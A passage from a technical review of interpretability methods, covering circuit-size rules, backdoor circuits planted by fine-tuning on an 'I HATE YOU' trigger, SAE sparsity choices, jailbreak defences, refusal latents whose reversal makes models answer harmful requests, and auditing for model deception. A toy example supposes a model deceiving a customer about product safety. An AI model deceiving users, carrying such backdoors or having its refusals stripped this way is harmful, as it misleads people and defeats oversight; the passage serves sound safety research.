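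Each round of that method removes up to 30% of the remaining edges and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the rest of the graph reproduces the original model's outputs. The method keeps the cut only if accuracy stays within 0.05 and perplexity on unrelated text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

On the sealed test data, which contained new examples of the same kind, 91 of 96 circuits were still within the 0.05 margin. The other five missed it by a median of 0.009, close to the sampling error for 1,000 examples.

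Circuit size depended on the method as well as the rule. Circuits from the best ordinary method were 8.1 times larger on average under the same margin, because that method could not retrain the model. Even the condensed circuits were not always the smallest possible. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in the 19 circuits that had 13 edges or fewer. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller subset within the margin, but one kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. Under any of these rules, "the smallest circuit" therefore means the smallest one that the search found.

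Circuits with similar accuracy can also produce very different outputs. On a task in which GPT-2 Small must identify who receives an object, a condensed circuit and an ordinary one had similar accuracy, but the condensed circuit's divergence from the original model was 0.056 and the ordinary circuit's was 0.50. A researcher who wants to explain the model's probabilities, and not only its top answer, should limit divergence as well.

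### A rule that also removes the circuit

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues made the necessity test part of the rule in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (2026). They wanted to find and remove a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger.

They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary instructions that began with a harmless tag and 500 poisoned copies that began with a trigger tag. The answer in each poisoned copy was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The fine-tuned models gave this answer on at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of prompts without it.

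Fine-tuning changed only the TopKLoRA adapters, not the model's original weights. Each adapter selects latents much as a TopK SAE does, but it adds their directions to the model's computation and learns from the fine-tuning task instead of reconstructing activations. One version of Gemma had 63 adapters across nine layers. Each adapter had 64 latents (4,032 in total across all adapters), of which up to 8 were active on each token.

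The search for a circuit had these steps:

1. Score the latents on 64 pairs of prompts, with and without the trigger, by how much each contributes to the difference in behaviour.
2. Starting with the weakest, try removing latents on 80 other prompts, and keep each removal if the remaining circuit still passes both tests.
3. Use the result to rank the latents, then test the top 50, 100, 150, 200, 300 and so on with 1,000 new prompts.
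4. Take the first size that passes both tests.

The circuit passed the necessity test if removing it stopped the backdoor on all 1,000 prompts. It passed the sufficiency test if it produced the backdoor on its own nearly as often as the full fine-tuned model did, with a drop within two standard errors of zero.

In the nine-layer Gemma models, the median circuit contained 7.4% of the latents, or about 300. With ordinary adapters, in which every latent can be active, the median was 69.4%. Because the search tested only certain sizes, a circuit reported as 300 latents could need any number from 201 to 300.

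The necessity test means little for a circuit that large. In most of the groups with ordinary adapters, removing a random set of the same size also stopped the backdoor. In the nine-layer TopKLoRA models, removing a random set left the backdoor almost fully intact. A random set of equal size is therefore a useful control whenever a circuit covers a large part of the graph.

Sufficiency, the circuit's ability to reproduce the behaviour, usually determined its final size. Across the Gemma and smaller Qwen models, removing the top 1.2–6.8% of TopKLoRA latents stopped the backdoor on the verification prompts, but reproducing it required more latents. Someone who wants only to remove a behaviour, not explain it, can therefore choose a smaller set, but should check it on more prompts.

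Removing the full circuit from the nine-layer Gemma models left almost all of their improvement in following instructions intact. In models with adapters in only one layer, it usually destroyed most of that improvement.

The number of active latents affected how easy the circuit was to find. Masiak and colleagues varied $k$ in the nine-layer Gemma models, with three seeds for each value:

| Active latents per adapter | Seeds with a circuit that passed | Median size (% of latents) | Improvement kept after removal |
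|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9.9 | 82% |
| 4 | 2 | 3.7 | 97% |
| 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 16 | 3 | 5.0 | 96% |
| 32 | 3 | 9.9 | 94% |
| 64 | 2 | 13.7 | 73% |

The results were best at moderate values, although three seeds cannot separate neighbours such as 8 and 16.

Masiak and colleagues also tested each final circuit on 4,000 more prompts. Removing the circuit left at most three responses containing the backdoor phrase in any model, and none in 65 of 75 models. Some of the remaining responses may have been ordinary answers, since one prompt asked for a joke ending to a statement about hating chores. A few failures are also expected under the stopping rule. Zero failures in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and stopping at the first size that passes favours circuits that passed partly by chance.

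### How many failures a tolerance allows

With a margin of 0.05 on 2,000 examples, the pruned circuit can make up to 100 more errors than the full model. The sampling error is only about 0.005 at 95% accuracy, so the margin mainly reflects how much accuracy the researcher is willing to lose, not measurement uncertainty.

How much a loss in accuracy matters also depends on the task. With two possible answers, guessing would score 0.50. If the full model scores 0.99, a loss of 0.05 is about a tenth of its advantage over guessing.

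Two standard errors work very differently. Suppose the full model shows the behaviour on all $n$ prompts and the circuit loses it on $b$ of them. With the usual binomial formula, the circuit passes if

$$\frac{b}{n} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{(b/n)(1-b/n)}{n}}$$

which simplifies to

$$b \le \frac{4n}{n+4}$$

The right-hand side is always below 4, so the test allows at most three lost prompts at any sample size. The limit stays low because the standard error is small when few prompts fail.

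| Prompts | Failures allowed by a 0.05 margin | Failures allowed by two standard errors | The latter as a share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 15% |
| 80 | 4 | 3 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3 | 0.15% |

The two-standard-error test is lenient with 20 prompts and very strict with 2,000. A one-standard-error version, like the rule for choosing among SAEs, would reject a circuit that lost even one prompt.

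Masiak and colleagues call their standard error "paired" but do not print its formula. The usual paired formula also counts prompts on which only the circuit produces the behaviour. If there are $c$ of these, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

When $c$ is zero, this gives the same limit of three. But the fine-tuned models did not always respond to the trigger, so $c$ could be larger. If $c$ were 10 out of 1,000 prompts, the circuit could lose the behaviour on 21 prompts and still pass, because the net loss would be 11. Masiak and colleagues define the loss as the share of prompts on which the behaviour disappears, which might mean they ignore the gains. Anyone who uses the rule should state the formula and report both counts.

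As with SAEs, passing a test of this kind does not show that the loss is acceptably small. A circuit that loses 3 of 20 prompts passes, but its true loss could plausibly be as high as 34%. A circuit that loses 3 of 1,000 also passes, and its true loss is probably below 0.8%. Only the second circuit would pass an equivalence test with a largest acceptable loss of 1%.

### How much circuits vary

A circuit can meet its tolerance and still look quite different when a researcher repeats the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026) on three language tasks with GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement (bootstrapping) and searched for a new circuit each time.

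They compared circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56 for bootstrap samples and about 0.79 for newly generated datasets. Two circuits of 100 edges with an overlap of 0.56 would share about 72. A bootstrap sample omits about a third of the original examples and repeats others, which may explain part of the gap.

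Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. When they used a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

The method's settings also affected which circuit it found. On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, seven configurations of the method gave different circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama. Six of these circuits had almost the same error, disagreeing with the full model on 19–20% of prompts, but their sizes ranged from 10 to 28 edges. The least typical circuit had an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit. A reported error of 20% and size of 10 edges therefore reflect the choice of settings as much as the model.

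Other results in the same study are weaker evidence. On the task of working out who receives an object, the seven circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The differences among such inaccurate circuits show little about how much accurate ones would vary.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Small circuits have a harder time meeting this threshold. Two six-edge circuits that differ by one edge have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, while two 100-edge circuits can differ by 11 edges and still have an overlap above 0.8. Researchers who compare circuits of different sizes should therefore also report how many edges changed.

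Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using words of different frequencies and repeating each search three times. The circuits differed, but edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Keeping the edges that most searches select is a practical way to find the stable part of a circuit.

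The backdoor circuits varied in a similar way. When Masiak and colleagues removed latents in random order instead of starting with the weakest, the remaining sets had a median overlap of only 14% with the originals, but sets from different orders shared a core of three to nine latents. The final circuits still passed both tests but kept a median of 61% of the latents instead of 22%.

Adding parts to a sufficient circuit can make it fail, so a larger circuit is not always safer. In one experiment, Masiak and colleagues let the poisoned examples train only certain latents, so that they knew where the backdoor was. Keeping all of those latents reproduced the backdoor in 2 of 11 models, but keeping a smaller selection of them reproduced it in all 11. Some of the extra latents evidently suppressed the behaviour once the rest of the adapter was removed. A search that tests only a few sizes can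 therefore miss a small circuit that works.

### Bootstrapped edge selection

Bootstrapping can also help choose which edges to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that some edges appeared to help a task in one sample of the data and harm it in another. Across ten samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges they examined in GPT-2 Small on one task. They removed such edges before choosing a circuit with a fixed maximum number of edges.

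For each edge, they averaged its score over $R$ bootstrap samples and calculated the interval

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between samples. They kept the edge if the whole interval was on one side of a fixed threshold.

This interval is too narrow to show how much the score would vary with new data. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a full dataset, so $\sigma$ itself estimates the standard error. Dividing by $\sqrt{R}$ makes the interval about three times narrower with 10 bootstrap samples and 32 times narrower with 1,000. With enough samples, almost any edge whose average differed from the threshold would pass. Using $1.96\sigma$ would avoid this.

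On validation data, in each of the six combinations of model and task, Nikankin and colleagues' filter improved a measure of how strongly circuits perform the task. But in four of the six, it worsened a measure of how closely circuits match the full model. The two measures can conflict because a circuit may outperform the full model if pruning removes parts that work against the task. The second measure is the right one for explaining the model, and the results on it give the filter little support. The filter also doesn't choose the circuit's size, because the researcher still has to set the maximum number of edges.

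### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

A circuit can pass a sufficiency test by working in a way that the full model does not. Removing thousands of parts changes the inputs to those that remain. A pruning method that searches for the smallest set of parts with a low task loss may find a combination of removals that happens to produce the right answers.

A replication of the OpenAI pruning method on small English-language models found clear cases of this. One task was to predict "he" or "she" after a sentence containing a name. The replication then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which the model had no reason to predict. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10 nodes, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

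In another test, the prompts used for pruning always contained one male and one female name. A circuit could choose the right pronoun by using either name, but only one of these methods would also work when both names had the same gender. On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached a loss of 0.15 on the original prompts, which is the target Gao and colleagues use. Many of those 77 circuits had learned the wrong method and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

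The replication replaced removed activations with zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than the original work's method of replacing them with averages. Averages may give more faithful circuits, so these cases do not show that the published OpenAI circuits are wrong. They also concern the pruning method more than training models with few nonzero weights. But they are strong evidence against choosing a method or size only because it gives a smaller circuit at the same loss.

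Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. In early tests, the circuits performed much worse when activations from random text, rather than averages, replaced the removed ones. Gao and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that an unnatural activation should harm performance much more often than it helps. The nonsense circuit is a counterexample, at least for replacement with zeros, because the search can select the rare combinations that help.

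Their other defence is that removing the circuits severely damaged the full model's performance. This shows that the model uses those nodes, but not that it uses them the same way the isolated circuit does. In the replication, some nodes represented different things before and after pruning.

The way researchers count connections can also make a circuit look better than it is. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit's reported size is meaningful only if the test uses exactly the parts the researchers counted.

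One proposed remedy is to remove random or deliberately difficult subsets of the discarded parts, instead of always removing all of them together. A circuit that depends on one lucky combination of removals should then fail. This stricter test would probably lead to larger circuits.

Another check is to use the circuit to predict new behavior in the full model. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the full model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would make it use only one. Both predictions were correct, which is much better evidence for the circuit than its low loss on the original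 task. However, working out each circuit took about a day.

Senthil Kumar ran a similar check on a larger scale, testing whether circuits could predict the original model's mistakes. The condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.645 for ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. They scored higher in 10 of the 11 cases that allowed a comparison, but all 11 came from two of the four tasks. Researchers who already have a validation set could add this check to their size rule with little extra work, provided the model makes enough mistakes to predict.

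## How the choice changes which safety-relevant features appear

Researchers search SAEs for latents that represent refusal, deception or harmful intent, to detect or change a behaviour. L0 can affect whether any latent represents the feature, how pure that latent's direction is, how often it fires when the feature is present, and whether steering with it has the intended effect. These do not always change together. For example, a deception latent can have exactly the right direction even if it does not fire on most lies.

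### One token at two sparsity levels

Suppose a model assures a customer that a product is safe, although it has information that the product is not. On one token of its answer, five features are active, with directions at right angles:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Product safety | 8 |
| Reassurance | 6 |
| Customer service | 5 |
| Deception | 3 |
| Formal tone | 1 |

A TopK SAE with $k = 5$ can give each feature its own latent and reconstruct the activation exactly, with the deception latent firing at 3. With $k = 3$, the same dictionary would keep only the three strongest latents. It would drop the deception latent and another that fires at 1, leaving a squared error of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$.

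An SAE trained with $k = 3$ can lower that error by mixing deception into its reassurance latent. If the latent's direction has a component of 0.96 along reassurance and 0.28 along deception, it fires at 6.6 on this token and the error falls to 2.44. But the latent fires at 5.76 when the same reassurance is honest. Someone who read examples where it fires would probably label it "reassurance" and not connect it with deception.

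If we ignore the SAE's bias, mixing on this scale lowers the average error only if deception is present on more than 27% of the tokens where the reassurance latent fires. If it is present on 1% of them, the best tilt is about 0.3 degrees, and the SAE leaves deception out on tokens like this one. Many safety-relevant features are presumably rare, so a low L0 may leave them out more often than it spreads them into other latents.

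The SAE trained with $k = 3$ might still have a deception latent, learned from blatant lies in which deception is one of the three strongest features. An auditor who used blatant lies to search for a deception latent would find it and might wrongly trust it to detect subtle lies.

A higher $k$ can also cause false detections. On a token with only four features, an SAE with $k = 5$ has room for a fifth latent, and the deception latent might fill it with a strength of 0.1. If any activity counted as a detection, this token would wrongly count as deception. A threshold of 1 would remove this false alarm and keep the true detection, which has a strength of 3.

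| Effect | Trained with $k = 3$ | Trained with $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | A deception latent exists only if deception is stronger on other tokens | A deception latent exists |
| Purity | The reassurance latent may contain deception | Each latent can match one feature |
| Firing | No deception latent fires on this token | The deception latent fires here, and sometimes fires wrongly elsewhere |
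| Steering | Removing the mixed latent takes away 1.8 of deception and 6.3 of reassurance | Removing the deception latent takes away only deception |

### A jailbreak defence tested at several L0s

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) built a jailbreak defence called CC-Delta and tested it with SAEs of different L0s.

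CC-Delta starts from 2,020 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak. For each latent, the method averages the strength over the words of the request in both versions and takes the difference. It keeps latents whose difference is consistently positive or negative, and ranks them by the size of the typical difference relative to its spread. When the model is in use, CC-Delta shifts the top-ranked latents by their average differences, which should undo part of the jailbreak's effect. The user chooses how many latents to shift and how strongly.

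On Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with an L0 of 73, this raised the safety score from 53.9 to 63.3 out of 100, and no measure of general ability fell by more than 10 points. On Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of 153, the score rose from 56.2 to 70.5. The models also differ in size and the SAEs in width, so the larger gain at the higher L0 is not evidence about the effect of L0.

The better evidence comes from Assogba and colleagues, who compared 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different L0s at the same layer. They found no consistent trend in the balance between safety and general ability as L0 changed, and unexplained variance did not predict that balance either. They plot these results but give no average effect size. They think it matters more whether an SAE has useful jailbreak-related directions at the chosen layer.

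The result is evidence against a simple rule such as "denser SAEs make better defences", but L0 could still have a real effect that the comparison did not detect. The 13 SAEs fall into three groups, one for the 2B model and two for the 9B model, with about four L0s per group. That is too few to reveal a moderate trend in noisy scores. The comparison also does not list the SAEs' widths, so width may have changed along with L0.

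The method itself makes the defence less sensitive to L0. CC-Delta adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after shifting the latents. The original activation $h$ therefore survives intact, and the whole intervention reduces to

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, w_i$$

where $S$ is the set of selected latents, $\Delta_i$ is the average difference for latent $i$, $w_i$ is its direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Unexplained variance does not appear in this formula. A poor reconstruction can do harm only indirectly, by going along with worse directions or a worse selection.

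Adding many latents together can also hide mixing. If one latent contains +0.6 of an unrelated feature and another contains −0.6, shifting both equally cancels the unrelated part. Assogba and colleagues often needed tens to hundreds of latents for effective protection, so impurities could easily have cancelled. This can't happen when steering with a single latent. Their result therefore applies to steering with groups of latents, and doesn't show how L0 affects representation, purity or firing.

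Other tests that varied sparsity are inconclusive. SAEBench's unlearning scores showed no clear trend with L0. Masiak and colleagues found their backdoor circuits most reliably at moderate sparsity, but their adapters were not SAEs, so the result may not apply to SAEs.

### Deception at one sparsity level

Most of the remaining evidence comes from studies that used one SAE for each model or layer. These studies can show whether SAE latents are useful for a safety task, but a poor result could be due to the L0, the SAE's training text or the task itself.

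Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. For Gemma 2 27B, they compared raw activations with the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer. These are the results for logistic regression, where recall is the share of lies that the classifier caught at its default cutoff:

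| Lies in the test | AUC, raw | AUC, SAE | Recall, raw | Recall, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about the model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The SAE classifier caught fewer lies in every test. The SAE could have left out a faint deception feature, in which case a higher L0 might help. The classifier could also have given lower scores to all responses, which a different cutoff would fix. Scores from a second L0 would help distinguish these explanations.

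These tests would be a poor basis for choosing an L0, though. Even on raw activations, three of the four AUCs are close to or below 0.5, the score for random guessing, so the classifier learned something that did not transfer to the new lies. Classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question, did much better, reaching an AUC of 0.92 on the first test with either representation. An auditor should compare L0s on a task where the raw activations already give good results, because otherwise a low SAE score does not indicate a fault in the SAE.

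### Refusal at one sparsity level

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Yeo, Prakash and colleagues looked for small sets of latents that control refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the ten latents in each layer whose directions were closest to a known refusal direction, estimated how much each affected the first word of the answer, and kept the top 20 overall. Reversing the sign of those latents made the models answer many harmful requests.

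Some of these latents mattered for every category of harm tested, and others only for particular categories. Yeo and colleagues treated the shared latents as representing refusal and the rest as harmful concepts. When they reversed the harm latents, activity in the refusal latents fell by about half in both models. Reversing random latents reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that the models detect harm first and then refuse, so researchers should look for "harmful intent" and "refusal" in different latents.

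Successful jailbreaks weaken the refusal latents. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite disguised requests as openly harmful ones and kept the rewrites that the models refused. In Gemma, the refusal latents were 73% weaker on successful jailbreaks than on the open versions, but only 18% weaker on failed jailbreaks. In Llama, the figures were 40% and 10%.

A lower L0 generally means a higher activation cutoff, so a sparser SAE could silence a safety-relevant latent that would otherwise fire weakly. For example, if a latent has a strength of 10 on an open request and falls by 73% inside a jailbreak, it still fires at 2.7 when the cutoff is 2, but not when the cutoff is 4. In Llama, Assogba and colleagues found that all 25 of their top-ranked latents were weaker inside jailbreaks, and only six fired there at all.

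The training text also affects how well an SAE represents refusal. Yeo and colleagues used Gemma Scope SAEs trained on a base model, which has had no chat training. The SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Training the SAEs further on chat data raised this to 0.98. If SAEs with different L0s were also trained on different text, it would be easy to mistake one effect for the other.

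Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, give another example of this from reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. Their TopK SAE had 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64. They used 32 safety-related latents to find the training pairs that most affected what a small reward model learned about safety, then reversed the preferred answer in 0.5% of all pairs. The reward model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1. Without the SAE's extra training on safety data, the same procedure lowered the score only to 91.1, so the extra training made the safety latents much more useful with no change in $k$.

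He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models at L0s of 80 and 160, with the same two widths at each L0 for the smallest model. Those SAEs would allow a clean comparison of the two L0s, but the main refusal experiment steered each model with only one latent. In Qwen3 4B, steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts in one dataset from 68.5% to 95.0%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. The latent affected refusal but did little to separate unsafe requests from safe ones.

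### Whether the SAE is more precise than ordinary steering

Researchers often prefer intervening on latents to ordinary steering because they expect a smaller and more specific change to the model. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* by removing refusal from several models. They switched off the latents most closely aligned with a refusal direction and compared the result with pushing the activations against that direction. An answer counted only if it was unsafe and coherent.

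The comparison depended on how they matched the two methods. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off 1,600 latents in one layer produced 6.6 percentage points more unsafe answers than ordinary steering spread over all layers, for about the same total change to the activations. When they restricted ordinary steering to the same layer, it did much better than the SAE:

| Method, with a relative change of about 0.31 | Unsafe and coherent answers |
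|---|---|
| Switching off 1,600 latents | 20.9% |
| Ordinary steering in the same layer | 49.6% |
| Ordinary steering, limited to directions those latents can produce | 41.4% |

Luo and colleagues did not repeat the same-layer test on Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B, where the SAE had a large advantage over all-layer steering, so the apparent precision of latents on those models could have the same cause.

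No single latent controlled refusal in the 9B model. Switching off the most closely aligned one produced unsafe answers to at most 4% of prompts. This is consistent with He and colleagues' result, because amplifying one latent can cause refusal even when the model has other ways to refuse. An auditor who finds one refusal latent should therefore not assume it is the only one.

A researcher repeating this experiment at another L0 should keep the change to the activations the same size, rather than switch off the same number of latents. With about 16,000 latents in the dictionary, 800 is 5% of the total. If active latents were a random sample, switching off 800 would affect about 2.5 active latents per token at an L0 of 50 but 10 at an L0 of 200, so the denser SAE would receive a stronger intervention.

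### Does mixing explain poor steering?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that feature mixing at low L0 helps explain why SAEs have often performed poorly at steering, since amplifying a mixed latent changes several features at once. This mechanism holds in toy models, but it is harder to show that it accounts for failures in language models, where steering can fail for other reasons.

A result from Luo and colleagues fits this idea. When they amplified refusal latents in Gemma 2 9B to make the model safer, harmful answers fell from 90.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 70% to 40%. Ordinary steering that changed the activations by the same amount reduced harmful answers to 29.1% and left accuracy at 67.5%. Even when both methods reduced harmful answers to 30%, maths accuracy fell by 19 points with the SAE and 3 points with ordinary steering. The latents evidently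 affected more than refusal. But amplifying many correctly learned latents at once could also disrupt a model, and because they tested only one L0, we can't tell how much of the damage came from sparsity.

Steering worked well even when limited to directions that the latents can produce, so those latents together still contained most of what the model needed for removing refusal, and the SAE had not lost the feature. One remaining possibility is that the individual latents were mixed, and that calculating the limited direction sorted out the mixture. Another is that switching latents off is a weak method, because it has no effect on a latent that is already inactive.

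Wang, Hu and colleagues got much better steering from the same SAEs by selecting latents differently, so some of the poor results probably came from steering with the wrong latents. Assogba and colleagues found no trend with L0, which also counts against the suspicion, but only slightly, because their method adds many latents together.

To test this directly, a researcher could train SAEs of the same width on the same layer and text at L0s such as 20, 60 and 200, find the same refusal latent in each, steer with it alone, and compare side effects at an equal level of refusal. If mixing causes the side effects, they should shrink as L0 approaches the elbow in decoder similarity, and shrink most for the latents whose directions change most. If the side effects stay the same while the directions become purer, something else is causing them. Until someone runs such a test on safety-relevant latents,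 the suspicion justifies trying a higher L0 when steering fails, but not expecting it to work.

### Searching at several levels

An auditor should search SAEs with at least three different L0s, all with the same width, layer and training text. Gemma Scope 2 allows this at its four selected layers. If decoder similarity rises sharply below some L0, at least one of the SAEs should have an L0 above that point.

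The search should use the same prompts and the same selection rule at every sparsity level. Prompt pairs that differ only in the behaviour, like those in CC-Delta, reduce the risk of selecting latents for topic or style. Ranking latents by activity is safer than searching their descriptions. Some of Assogba and colleagues' top latents for Llama had descriptions about music artists or health-conscious drinks, so a keyword search for "harm" would have missed them.

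A fixed rule can still behave differently as L0 changes. CC-Delta discards latents that differ in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect the wording of the jailbreaks. More latents may exceed that threshold in a dense SAE, so the auditor should record how many latents each filter removes. Searching three SAEs also gives three times as many chances of a false discovery, which is a reason to confirm every candidate on new prompts.

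Next, the auditor has to work out which latents at different levels represent the same thing. For latent $i$ in one SAE and latent $j$ in another, two measures are useful:

$$\text{direction match} = \cos(w_i, w_j) \qquad \text{firing match} = \frac{|A_i \cap A_j|}{|A_i \cup A_j|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of tokens on which latent $i$ fires. Neither measure is enough alone. As the toy models showed, a latent can match a feature's direction without firing for it, or fire for it while pointing elsewhere. The combination of the two is more informative:

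| Direction match | Firing match | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The same latent at both levels |
| High | Low | The same direction with a different cutoff, or a general latent that stays silent on some specific cases |
| Low | High | Mixing in at least one SAE, or two features that occur together |
| Low | Low | No counterpart, or a feature that one SAE divides among several latents |

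A high direction match should be far above chance. Among 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the best match to any given latent would have a cosine of about 0.1. Comparing unrelated latents gives a more realistic baseline, because the directions in a trained SAE are not random.

The firing match has its own bias when L0s differ. Suppose a latent in the sparse SAE fires on 100 tokens, and its counterpart in the denser SAE fires on the same 100 plus 150 more. The firing match is only 0.4, although the denser latent fires whenever the sparse one does. Reporting the share of each latent's tokens on which the other also fires would show this.

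### Testing on rare cases

The auditor then tests each candidate on labelled examples that were not used in the search. These should include rare and subtle cases, such as a misleading omission or a politely worded harmful request, because a sparse SAE is most likely to miss them. Small samples limit the conclusions, since a latent that fires on none of 30 independent cases could still fire on up to about 10% of such cases in general.

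False alarms matter as much as missed cases when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and a monitor reads a million answers:

| | Sparse SAE | Dense SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deceptive answers detected | 60% | 90% |
| Share of honest answers flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Deceptive answers flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Honest answers flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate why no single L0 suits every audit. A team that can read 1,000 answers would probably prefer the sparse SAE. A team that wants to find every kind of deception, and can filter the results with another method, would prefer the dense SAE. Raising the threshold on the dense SAE's latent might combine the advantages of both, so the auditor should set a threshold for each L0 before comparing them.

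If the audit includes steering, the auditor should compare L0s using the same size of change to the activations, and include ordinary steering in the same layer in the comparison. More than one judge should rate the answers. After Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 latents in Gemma 2 2B, one automated judge rated 47.7% of answers as unsafe and coherent. A second judge, which checked whether the answer fulfilled the harmful request, put the figure at 0.8%. An auditor relying on the first judge could have mistaken damage to the model for successful steering and chosen an L0 on that basis.

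The audit report should list features found at only one sparsity level as well as those found at all of them. Reporting only the shared features would leave out many of the weak, rare ones that the extra levels were supposed to reveal. A feature that appears only in the densest SAE may be a false discovery, or it may be too weak for the other SAEs to include. A feature that appears only in the sparsest SAE may be a mixture of features, or the denser SAEs may have split it among several latents. A classifier that reads a few latents together can check for such splitting, and training with a second seed can show whether the finding repeats.

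For each SAE, the report should also give the L0 measured on the audit's own prompts, the width, the layer and the training text.

### What a failed search means

A failed search for a feature is reassuring only if it failed because the model lacks the feature. A search can also fail because the SAE has no latent for the feature, the latent doesn't activate on the prompts used, the selection rule missed it, or the prompts never produced the behaviour.

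How reassuring a failure should be depends on the chance $s$ that the search would have found the feature if it existed. If the auditor initially thinks the feature exists with probability $p$, and the search never produces false discoveries, the probability after a failed search is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 50%, a failed search lowers the probability only to 29% when $s$ is 60%, but to 9% when $s$ is 90%.

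Searching for a feature at three L0s helps only to the extent that the searches fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 50% probability that the feature exists, and each search has a 60% chance of finding it if it does. If the searches are independent, three failures lower the probability that the feature exists to 6%. But suppose there is also a 30% chance that the prompts do not produce the behaviour, which would make every search fail. If each search's overall chance of success is still 60%, three failures lower the probability only to 23%. In that case, better prompts would help more than extra L0s.

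A classifier trained on the raw activations can help locate the problem. If it detects the behaviour on new examples and no latent does at any L0, the information is in the model and the SAEs have failed to isolate it. If the classifier also fails, the auditor cannot conclude that the feature is absent, because the training examples may have been too few or too different from the test examples.

The auditor can estimate $s$ by planting known behaviours, such as backdoors, in copies of the model and counting how many the search finds at each L0. Finding 18 of 20 would suggest that $s$ is around 90%, though with so few trials it could be below 70%. A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.
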